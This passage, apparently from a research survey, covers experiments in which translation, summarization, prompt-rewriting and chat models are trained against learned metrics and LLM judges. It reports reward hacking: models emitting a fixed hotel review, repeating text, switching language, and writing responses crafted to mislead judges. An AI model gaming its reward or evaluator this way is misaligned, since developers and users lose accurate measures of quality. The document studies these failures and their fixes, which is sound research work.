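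In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal account. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak. A construction could have satisfied it without being Yang–Mills theory. Lean's kernel could not have detected this, because the proof of the weaker theorem was correct.

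The committee therefore wrote its own stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Writing those tests required people who knew which properties a physicist would insist on before using the name. The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on, an issue that no formal statement covers.

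## Experiments that optimize against similarity and entailment models

In most of these tests and audits, the writer had not been trained on the judge's scores. Translation researchers have trained writers this way for years, using learned metrics such as COMET as the reward. Their experiments show which wrong outputs a writer produces when it is optimized only for a high score.

### A hotel review for every sentence

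One way to train on a metric is *minimum risk training*. For each source sentence $x$ with reference translation $y$, the writer proposes several candidates $\hat y$, and training lowers

$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\hat y}P(\hat y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y,y),$$

where $P$ is the probability that a writer with parameters $\theta$ gives to a candidate, and the loss $\Delta$ is larger when the metric's score is worse. Training therefore shifts probability from low-scoring candidates to high-scoring ones. It needs only the scores, so any metric will do.

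In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this method to fine-tune ordinary translation models against several metrics in six language directions. One metric was BLEURT, a regression model that compares a translation with a human reference. Fine-tuning an English-to-German model against BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its score on BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with the reference, fell to zero.

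The translation model trained against BLEURT had learned to produce a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Two versions of the review, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. Training against another metric, BARTScore, which relies on the probabilities a language model assigns to text, produced strings of "Mallorca! Mallorca! Mallorca!"

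Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, and some of BLEURT's training examples came from such data. They suggest that this made the reviews easy for the translation model to produce and led BLEURT to score them too highly. They did not test this by removing the reviews. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the data contain the reviews in English too, yet training a German-to-English model against BLEURT caused no collapse.

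### The same metric without a collapse

Two years earlier, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, had optimized BLEURT with much better results. Their models translated German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each sentence, they generated ten candidate translations and trained the model to favor the one with the highest BLEURT score over the one with the lowest. BLEURT scores rose by between 11% and 80%. For Japanese, BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8, but the translations remained sensible.

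The paper concludes, on thin evidence, that the BLEURT-trained models tend to have better adequacy (relevance of meaning) and coverage (less missing meaning). Crowdworkers compared about 150 pairs of translations from three of the languages, mostly by checking them against a reference because few could read the source. For adequacy, the BLEURT-trained model won 24% of comparisons with the original model and lost 22%, practically a tie. For coverage, it won 23% and lost 17%, a gap that chance would produce about a quarter of the time. A model trained on a version of BLEU did better on adequacy against the same original model, winning 26% and losing 16%. Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better, 10 about the same and 5 worse, but they knew which model had produced each translation.

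So the 2021 study is stronger evidence that the writer did not exploit BLEURT than that it improved. The 2021 and 2023 studies used different training methods and versions of BLEURT, but their outcomes most likely differed because of the output language. Yan and colleagues also saw no collapse in any of their three translation directions into English, where the BLEURT score peaked after 100 to 550 training steps. For translation into German, it kept climbing until step 5,750. Perhaps BLEURT was trained on more or better ratings of English, though neither study tested this. The choice of when to stop training can't explain the difference, because both studies kept the version of the writer with the highest BLEURT score.

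Yan and colleagues found two fixes: mixing the BLEURT reward with ordinary training on reference translations, and averaging BLEURT with a second metric. With either BERTScore or COMET as the second metric, the repeated sentences disappeared and several other metrics improved. They did not ask human readers whether the translations had improved too.

### WALAR and the gaps in quality estimation

Reference translations are scarce for many languages, so a developer may have to use quality estimation, which needs none. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, studied what happens when quality estimation becomes the reward. They give an example in which the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. Two leading metrics gave high scores to four bad outputs:

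| Output | xCOMET (best is 100) | MetricX (−25 to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese translation, followed by a copy of itself | 90.0 | −2.9 |
| A Korean translation | 97.9 | −2.4 |
| An English paraphrase | 99.2 | −3.1 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented addition | 81.1 | −2.1 |

The first trick, repeating the translation, works because these metrics accept an optional reference after the translation in the same input. The metric treats the copy as a reference that matches the translation perfectly. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, learned to do this in every output. Larger models did not, but they found other ways to exploit the metrics.

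Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, with MetricX as the only reward. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.7% before training to 92.4% afterwards.

Their remedy, WALAR, adds two terms to the reward. The first is a language check, which gives any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. The second is a word-alignment score, which uses embeddings to match words in the source with words in the translation. If $a$ words match, the source has $m$ words and the translation has $n$, the score is

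$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad P=\frac an,\quad R=\frac am .$$

Added words lower $P$ and omitted words lower $R$. For output in the right language, the total reward is the MetricX score plus $20F$. Alignment also rewards words copied from the source, so another program masks foreign-language passages before the check.

Suppose the source is "cancel every meeting except the client's" and the output is a three-word translation of "cancel every meeting". If all three words match, $P=1$, $R=1/2$ and $F=2/3$, so the writer loses 6.7 points of reward. But if the writer drops one "not" from a 40-word sentence and translates the rest perfectly, it loses only 0.25 points, which a slightly more fluent sentence could easily recover in the MetricX score. The alignment term therefore protects against missing clauses much better than against missing negations.

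The ablation leaves out parts of the reward during training to show what each term contributes. The last two columns cover translation from seven test languages. spBLEU is a multilingual variant of BLEU. Outputs in the wrong language receive the minimum xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
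| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three terms | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The model trained with the language check alone had the highest xCOMET score, but its spBLEU was below the original model's. Its translations were also too long compared with the human references, which averaged 62 tokens. A developer who relied on xCOMET would have chosen this model over the one trained with all three terms. The metrics also disagreed when Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the alignment term. Raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 but made both learned metrics slightly worse. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by spBLEU because they suspected that the training had inflated the learned metrics.

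Other evidence suggests that the full reward did improve translation. LLaMAX3's average score from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge given reference translations, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, native speakers preferred the new model's translations in 42% of cases and the original's in 24%, and rated the other 34% as equal. From English to Kannada, they preferred the new model's in 51% of cases and the original's in 10%. The raters did not compare translations from models trained with different rewards, so their preferences don't show how much the alignment term helped. On spBLEU, the new model still scored well below NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters, averaging 19.5 to its 24.3.

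### Retraining the judge

A developer can also retrain the judge on the writer's latest outputs instead of adding terms to the reward. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) began with a reward model as the judge. It distinguished GPT-4o's English translations of Chinese video subtitles from those of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 99.5% accuracy. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B against this judge, the reward kept rising, but the model began to add things that were not in the subtitles. The 99.5% accuracy applied to translations from the two original models, and training had produced text unlike either.

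GPT-4o, which also graded the results, gave the writer an average of 3.13 points before this training and 3.26 after it. Training the same model to imitate GPT-4o's translations instead gave 3.46. Li and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the writer's new outputs and continued training the writer, which raised its grade to 3.68. Another round lowered the grade to 3.53, although the CometKiwi score rose slightly. GPT-4o's grades are a biased measure here because the reward model had learned to favor GPT-4o's own translations.

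### Why a second metric is a weak check

A common precaution is to optimize one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* why this may not be enough. The problem, which they call *metric interference*, arises when researchers evaluate outputs with a metric that influenced them, or with a related metric.

Their main experiment involved no training. The writer produced 20 translations of each sentence, and the system kept the one that agreed best with the others according to a metric $M$:

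$$\hat h=\arg\max_{h}\ \frac1N\sum_{h'}M(x,h,h').$$

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* chooses among a model's translations by scoring each one against the others instead of against a human reference. When COMET was used for this scoring in English-to-Chinese translation, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. Normally, a gain of that size means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Three related learned metrics, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, also improved. But BLEURT, another learned metric, fell slightly, and two word-overlap scores, BLEU and chrF, fell by 10% and 8%. In the other three language directions, all the learned metrics agreed on whether the translations had improved.

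A lower overlap score could reflect good translations in different words, so this disagreement alone doesn't show which metrics were wrong. Human ratings from a later dataset give clearer evidence that COMET overstated the quality of translations selected with COMET, relative to translations from systems that had not used it. COMET's scores were also distorted, though less, when BLEURT was used for selection.

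A simple model explains how the distortion spreads. Let $X$ be true quality, $S$ an error that two metrics share, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ their separate errors, so that

$$M_1=X+S+E_1,\qquad M_2=X+S+E_2 .$$

Suppose these quantities are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1 for $X$ and 0.5 for each of the others. If a translation scores two points above average on $M_1$, its expected quality is one point above average, but its expected score on $M_2$ is 1.5 points above average, so $M_2$ overstates the improvement by 50%.

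In this example, the two metrics correlate at 0.75, the same correlation that Pombal and colleagues found between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. But the correlation would also be 0.75 if the metrics shared no error and quality had a variance of 1.5, and then $M_2$ would measure the improvement correctly. The correlation between two metrics therefore can't show whether one is a fair check on the other, and human ratings are needed to find out.

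The same problem affects rewards that combine two metrics. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) averages CometKiwi with LaBSE, a similarity model that gives sentences in different languages comparable embeddings. The paper includes LaBSE to prevent fluent but unfaithful translations, and cites a correlation of 0.53 between the two scores as evidence that they complement each other. That correlation comes from ordinary translations, before any optimization. LaBSE also gives the maximum score to a copy of the source sentence, because the two embeddings are identical and their cosine similarity is exactly 1. Only CometKiwi could discourage copying.

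Interference was milder when Pombal and colleagues used metrics only to select training data. They trained a small model on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million, and each metric gave its highest or nearly highest score to the model trained on its own selection. Most metrics still scored models trained on selected data above those trained on random data. Interference also affected LLM judges. Choosing translations with Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores fell.

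To correct COMET scores, Pombal and colleagues trained a program to predict them from several other metrics, using translations that COMET had not selected. They tested it on a translation contest in which one system had used COMET to choose its outputs. On a measure of agreement with human rankings, where 1 is perfect, the corrected score and plain COMET both reached 0.828. Among the strongest systems, the corrected score did slightly better, at 0.685 against 0.678. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX gave 0.820 and 0.822, so replacing COMET with a related metric did not help. A version of the correction that used more reference-based metrics and outputs from more systems reached 0.866.

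### Entailment as a reward for summaries

An entailment model seems well suited to training a summarizer, since a faithful summary should follow from its source. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tested this on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Models trained on this dataset often add unsupported details, because the human-written summaries they learn from do too. The reward for a finished summary $t$ of an article $s$ was essentially

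$$(1-\alpha)\log P(s\text{ entails }t)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t\mid s)}{\pi_0(t\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original summarizer and $\pi_\theta$ the one in training. The second term keeps the new model close to the old one, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

With $\alpha=0.1$, the share of summaries that the entailment model accepted rose from 64% to 95%. Human raters also found a large improvement in faithfulness. They had to answer "no" for any slight deviation, and they judged 27% of summaries fully supported before training and 57% after it. Another run used less random sampling and $\alpha=0.2$, which tied the model more closely to the original. After that training, the entailment model accepted 83% of summaries and the raters judged 39% fully supported, so the human-rated gain was less than half as large.

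One-way entailment favors vague summaries, and some measures suggested that the summaries lost information. They became 18% shorter, the share of their words taken directly from the article rose from 69% to 75%, and their word overlap with the human-written summaries fell from 45.3 to 41.8 on ROUGE-1. But human raters found that 78% of the summaries captured the important points, up from 62%. The lower overlap is probably not a real loss, because the raters found only 24% of the human-written summaries fully supported, and a summarizer that stops inventing details will also stop matching the ones invented in those summaries.

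The published figures let us estimate how often the judge accepted unsupported summaries. Before the writer was trained, the judge accepted 64 summaries in 100 but people found only 27 supported, so it accepted at least 37 unsupported ones. After training, the same subtraction gives at least 38, although the number of unsupported summaries had fallen from 73 to 43. The judge therefore accepted between 50% and 88% of unsupported summaries before training and at least 88% after it. The estimate is rough because people rated summaries of only 100 articles, while the judge's figures come from the whole test set.

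There seems to be no direct replication of this experiment with human raters, but later systems use the same idea. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) uses an entailment model to steer a search for answers based on retrieved documents. For each sentence $u_l$ of an answer with $L$ sentences, it takes the best score over the pieces of evidence $e$:

$$R=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max_{e}\left[w_{\text{ent}}P_{\text{ent}}+w_{\text{neu}}P_{\text{neu}}+w_{\text{con}}P_{\text{con}}\right].$$

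The contradiction weight, $w_{\text{con}}$, is strongly negative in order to remove false answers from the search. But the formula keeps only the most favorable piece of evidence, so if one passage contradicts a sentence and another is irrelevant to it, the irrelevant passage gives the higher score and the penalty disappears.

*MaxIM* (2026), which trains a summarizer to update its summary as new text arrives, addresses the other weakness of entailment by evaluating usefulness separately. One LLM prompt checks whether the source supports, contradicts or fails to support each claim. Another compares two summaries, first on truthfulness and then on how much they retain for later questions or replies. A summary that leaves out a user's instruction could pass the first check but should lose on usefulness if the judge recognizes the instruction as important.

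### Rewriting requests for image generators

Image generators often produce more attractive pictures when the request contains terms such as "digital painting" or "sharp focus". Some systems therefore rewrite a user's request before generating the image, which can change what the user asked for. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) trained a rewriter called Promptist, based on the small language model GPT-2. Given "A rabbit is wearing a space suit", it appends "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation".

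To protect the user's intent, Promptist's reward uses CLIP, a model that gives texts and images comparable embeddings. If $x$ is the original request and $i$ the image generated from the rewrite, the intent term is

$$\min\left(20\cdot\text{CLIP}(x,i)-5.6,\ 0\right).$$

Comparing the image with the user's original words is sensible because a rewriter that changed the subject could not also change the text used for the comparison. The similarity term reaches its maximum of zero at a similarity of 0.28, so greater similarity earns no further reward. A second term rewards images that a model predicts people will find more attractive than those from the original request. That model is also built on CLIP, so both terms depend on the same embeddings.

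Because the reward adds the terms together, a higher beauty score can make up for a loss of meaning. On one set of real requests, average similarity was 0.28 for the users' own words and 0.26 after rewriting. At 0.26 the intent term is −0.4, but the beauty score rose by 0.79, from 5.47 to 6.26. The net gain is about 0.39, close to the 0.36 gain in reward that Hao and colleagues report for these requests. They consider 0.26 relevant enough, and requests polished by human users also scored 0.26. However, their human test asked which images looked better, not whether the images still showed what the user wanted. During development, they had noticed that very long rewrites sometimes gave "aesthetically pleasing but misleading results", especially for short requests, and they varied the maximum length in training to discourage this.

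Later rewriters have kept much of this design. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses the same intent term with the same constants. *NeuroPrompts* (2023) instead uses PickScore, a CLIP-type model trained on users' choices between images, whose single score combines relevance and attractiveness. *PRISM* (2026) examines the request, the rewrite and the image, scores meaning, beauty and likely preference separately, and combines the three scores into one reward. Unless that reward requires a minimum score for meaning, a higher beauty score can still make up for a missing object.

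### Errors too small to notice

The failures in these experiments were easy to spot because a hotel review is clearly not a translation of a news report, and scores on the other metrics collapsed at the same time. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a metric's flaw only if some other metric doesn't share it. A writer that learned to drop a condition or change "must" to "should" might leave every score almost unchanged. Embedding models were weak at detecting such changes in the planted-error tests, so optimizing against a similarity score might do the most damage here.

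None of these studies counted such errors before and after optimization. Their human raters chose the better translation or the more attractive image, or checked whether a source supported a summary, but no user said whether the result was what they had meant. To test this directly, researchers could give the writer requests with known exceptions, quantities and negations, optimize the writer against the judge, and have people count how many of these details survive at each stage. They should also record the share of damaged outputs that the judge accepts, because it can rise even while the writer improves.

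## Experiments that train models against LLM judges

Unlike a similarity score, an LLM judge can follow instructions, for example to mark down any output that contains more or less than the user asked for. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their judges this instruction in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), then trained models to write responses that the judges would score highly. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton in their 2022 experiment, they used a strong model in place of human raters.

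### A strong judge and the judges it trained

The strong or "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored responses to a wide range of user requests from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The *non-reasoning* judges learned to give a score immediately. The *reasoning* judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then practiced by reinforcement learning, with the reward

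$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

for a score of $\hat s$ when the gold-standard score was $s$.

The writer models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each was trained for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to 1,000 held-out requests during training.

When writers were trained against non-reasoning judges, the training reward kept rising, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold-standard score peaked and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of a penalty for moving away from the original writer, and none prevented the fall. The writers probably exploited weaknesses in the training judges that gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, does not share.

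Both scores rose when writers were trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The gold-standard score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one writer, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that its high scores came from text that misled the judges. That writer also won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Arena-Hard benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 won 85.2%. It won only 39.1% of comparisons with o3-mini on the benchmark's harder technical requests. Another Llama writer, trained against a reasoning judge that compares two responses, won 90.8% of the creative-writing comparisons and 86.2% of the technical ones.

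The effect did not hold in every case. The two Qwen writers did less well on Arena-Hard, and the gold-standard score still fell when the reasoning judge had only 1.7 billion parameters.

### Using a stronger judge as the test

Developers often train a writing model against an inexpensive judge and check the result with a more capable one. Both scores can rise because the judges share a weakness, as can happen with two translation metrics. In this experiment, reading the responses settled whether that had happened.

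A stronger judge may be an especially poor check on judges it trained. Liu and colleagues also built reasoning judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning. Models trained against these judges ended up with low gold-standard scores, like those trained against non-reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good training judge must learn from the strong judge's reasoning. But judges that imitated this reasoning may also have picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so that responses that misled them misled gpt-oss-120b too. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because people did not rate the models' responses over the course of training.

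The wins on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, show that the weakness extends beyond gpt-oss-120b and the judges it trained. But GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge. All these judges date from 2025, so a current model might recognize the misleading responses.

Akter and colleagues did collect human ratings. The correlation between a Llama-3-70B judge and human raters fell from 0.79 to 0.58 during training, in addition to the decline with a GPT-4 judge described earlier. The summaries grew about 40% longer without conveying more, and the judges gave higher scores to text with bullet points and headers.

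Akter and colleagues try to catch this early by reformatting a response without changing its content and measuring how much the score moves. Their full system, which also tracks agreement with human labels, gave a warning a median of three checkpoints before raters noticed a decline. But it also relies on learned judges, because it accepts a reformatted text only if an embedding model gives a similarity above 0.85 and an entailment model finds entailment in both directions. People who checked samples of the altered texts found 87% equivalent to the originals.

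### Accuracy on a fixed test and value in training

Before training any writers, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 held-out examples. A value of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. The last column shows how the gold-standard score of writers trained against that judge later changed.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score |
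|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with a list of criteria for each request | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

The judge with the highest agreement failed in training, while training against the judge with the lowest agreement produced writers that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The fixed test contained only ordinary responses, not the unusual ones that training produces.

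A judge can also be less accurate and still teach more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small writers to answer medical and scientific questions. Their judges checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. In another version, the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced the better writer in seven of eight comparisons.

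The training method explains why. It samples eight responses to each question and updates the model based on the differences between their rewards, so the model learns nothing when all eight get the same reward. Ratings produce fewer ties, but this doesn't help a gate, which has to accept or reject each output on its own.

The seven gains were small, from 0.005 to 0.032 on a scale with a maximum of 1. With a weaker judge, ratings won only three of eight comparisons. The final grader was gpt-oss-120b, a model related to the better judge, and no people graded the responses. For other design choices too, more accurate judges were more useful for training. Judges that assessed all the criteria in one call were less accurate in seven of eight settings and produced the better writer in only six of 16 comparisons.

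In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a technical report from the company Gnani.AI, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) built a judge with 26 billion parameters that beat a 235-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, a standard test for judges. Training against this judge weakened some of the writer's other abilities, and a further round of training restored 81% of what it had lost.

### How judges age

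A judge can become less accurate without anyone optimizing against it, because developers switch to newer writers (the models whose answers it judges). Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this with nine writers in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. On competition-style mathematics problems, a weaker and mostly older group was right 17–26% of the time, and a stronger group 42–50%. Each judge saw a right and a wrong answer from the same writer and had to pick the right one. The researchers trained nine judges on each group's answers, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods.

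All nine judges trained on the weaker writers did worse on the stronger ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Of the nine judges trained on the stronger writers, eight did better on those writers than on the weaker ones. Judges seem to do best on the kind of answer they trained on. Stronger writers may also make subtler mistakes, but that alone can't explain the second result.

Retraining the judges on the stronger writers' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on the old answers changed little, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Updating an existing judge was nearly as good as training a new one for two of the three base models.

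New questions often reduced judges' accuracy more than new writers did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen, by up to 10.2 points. A deployed judge mostly receives new requests, so a test that reuses training questions will overstate its accuracy.

These tasks had known right answers, so the study did not measure whether judges get worse at recognizing preserved intent.

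### Where training with a judge worked

Judges have been more dependable as a reward when they had a correct answer to compare with. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to decide whether a writer's answer to a factual question meant the same as the known answer. People checked 100 answers from each of two stages and found that the judge had accepted no wrong answers, though it had rejected some right ones. Five other judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, also accepted no wrong answers. The samples are too small to rule out a low false-acceptance rate. If 50 of 100 answers were wrong, a judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers would still have about an 8% chance of accepting none of them.

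*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) rewards answers in the same way, with GPT-4o as the judge, and warns that weaker judges may accept long wrong answers. A model judging whether intent was preserved rarely has a correct output to compare with, for the same reason that quality estimation has no reference translation.

Adding checks to the reward can also help. *SemReward-VL* (2026) trained a model to describe behavior in videos for developmental assessments, with Qwen3-8B as a fixed judge. When the reward depended only on whether a description supported the clinician's conclusion, the model often wrote irrelevant or garbled text. *SemReward-VL* therefore added separate rewards for relevance and for readable, consistent text.

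Zhang and colleagues got good results without training by having a judge pick the best of several responses, with gpt-oss-120b grading the chosen one. The average gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. Both judges, including Qwen3-30B, which is unrelated to the grader, improved the results in every setting. The judges had each question's list of criteria, though, and searching through 40 candidates is much weaker optimization than 1,200 steps of training.

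### Requests with more than one reading

Suppose a user asks a database to "show the required experience for the best-paid role", and the database lists both minimum and preferred years of experience. A judge that accepts any valid reading will sometimes approve an answer this user did not want. *A²Search* (2025), a study of ambiguous questions, uses such a judge, with a prompt that lets an answer pass if it matches any of several listed answers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, instead trained Qwen3-4B to list the possible readings with an answer to each, so the user can choose.

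Their training reward came from a program, not an LLM judge. For database questions, the program ran the model's queries and compared the results with those of the correct queries. For questions about a passage of text, it counted the words that the model's answer shared with the expected one. This method is fast but crude, since "His name was Luca" scores only 40% when the expected answer is "Luca". An LLM judge that tests for the same meaning graded only the finished models.

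If an ambiguous question has a set $A$ of valid answers, and the program matches each with at most one of the model's answers, the reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(p,a)}\text{sim}(p,a),$$

where the sum runs over the matched pairs and $\text{sim}$ is their similarity. In the example, "minimum", "preferred" and "both" are all valid readings, so a model that answers two of them correctly earns 2/3. For a question with only one reading, the formula divides by the number of answers the model gave, so one right answer among three earns 1/3. Extra readings therefore cost nothing on ambiguous questions but reduce the reward on clear ones.

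After training, the model covered every valid reading of ambiguous database questions 74.1% of the time, up from 3.8%. On ambiguous questions about a text, full coverage rose from 45.5% to 61.0%. The database result is more reliable because it comes from running the queries, while the text result comes from a judge based on the same Qwen3-4B model as the model it judged.

The model also offered too many readings. On clear questions about a text, the judge matched only 40.7% of the model's answers to the accepted one, about the same as before training. Human annotators found that roughly nine in ten stated readings fitted the answers paired with them, but nobody asked users whether the readings included what they had meant. The study shows that training can teach a model to cover several possible intentions, but it does not test whether an LLM judge could supply the reward.

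### From response quality to preserved intent

Most of these experiments measured overall response quality, but Liu and colleagues' results apply directly to intent in one respect. Their prompt told the judge to prioritize precise execution of the user's instruction and to check for text crafted to earn a high score. The models trained against these judges still misled them, and further changes to gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not help.

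In other respects, checking intent may be easier. Liu and colleagues' writers could produce any text they liked, and the judge combined instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and detail in one score. Commands to a calendar program are much more constrained, because ordinary software can reject invalid ones. But a valid command can still omit the client's meeting from its exceptions, and the judge could miss an error that small even if it is hard to mislead in more obvious ways.

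Raj and colleagues rewarded a model for success on tasks that a program could check. The model improved at mathematics, science and instruction-following, but it became worse at answering in the requested language, which no reward depended on. On questions that required a passage from a text in an Indian language, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The model could apparently still read these languages, since accuracy roughly doubled among answers in the right script, although those answers were a self-selected minority. In a separate experiment, rewarding the model for using the right language restored the behavior.

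The translation model trained on MetricX alone had also drifted into writing in the wrong language. A developer can fix this with one rule because every request requires the right language. An exception for one client's meeting matters in only one request, so checking for such details would require a new list of criteria for each request, probably written by another model. Liu and colleagues tried this with criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request, and the gold-standard score still fell.

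## Translation contests and deployed systems

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests learned judges on a scale few laboratories could afford. Every entrant translates the same unseen documents. The organizers score the translations with learned metrics, and then human raters, many of them professional translators, rate many of the same translations. Only some teams train on such metrics or use them to choose among drafts. If tuning to a metric inflates its scores, the tuned systems should rank higher with the metrics than with people. The contest is therefore a natural experiment, although the tuning isn't assigned at random and the teams also differ in their models, data and budgets.

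### The automatic winners of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the contest covered 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Unbabel-Tower70B came first in all 11 in the automatic ranking, which averaged two metrics, CometKiwi and MetricX. In the human evaluation, it was in the top group of machine systems in eight pairs. It had the highest average score of any machine system only for English to Czech, and tied with GPT-4 for English to Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group in nine pairs.

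The organizers' likely explanation is that Unbabel's system used COMET to choose among its own drafts, while they used a COMET metric for the ranking. Unbabel also develops COMET, so one company supplied both a competing system and one of the two metrics used to rank it. The other metric, Google's MetricX, did not correct the ranking. Each metric gave its best system a 1, and Unbabel's average was 1.0 in every language pair, so it must have been first or very nearly first on both. Metric interference would produce this result, but a very good system would also score well on both metrics.

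For 2025 the organizers used five judges: the trained metrics CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. They added the LLM judges partly to reduce the bias towards tuned systems. However, when Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released the automatic scores, they warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some entrants had already used the LLM judges' prompt, GEMBA, as a training reward.

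In the WMT25 general translation task, automatic metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. People rated translations in 16 pairs, including 15 where the metrics had ranked it first. In those 15, it had the best human score of any machine translation system only for English to Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 of the 16. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggest that the gap between Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic and human results may come from its training, which used a larger version of XCOMET and a GEMBA judge based on DeepSeek V3 as rewards.

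The table shows how human raters judged the system that won the automatic ranking in some of the language pairs. Scores run from 0 to 100. The ranks include the professional human translation as an entrant, and a rank given as a range means the ratings did not clearly separate neighboring systems.

| Translation | Human rank of the automatic winner | Its human score | Best machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
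| 2024, English to Czech | 2 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| 2024, English to Japanese | 7 | 89.7 | 91.1 |
| 2024, English to Spanish | 5–9 | 88.9 | 93.4 |
| 2025, English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| 2025, English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| 2025, English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| 2025, English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Most of these gaps are modest. Among systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, Shy-hunyuan-MT was also the best in 10 language pairs. Tuning to metrics did not ruin its translations the way it had ruined the German translations of the model trained against BLEURT. The automatic ranking's main error was placing Shy-hunyuan-MT above much larger models that people preferred.

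### A near-total failure in Egyptian Arabic

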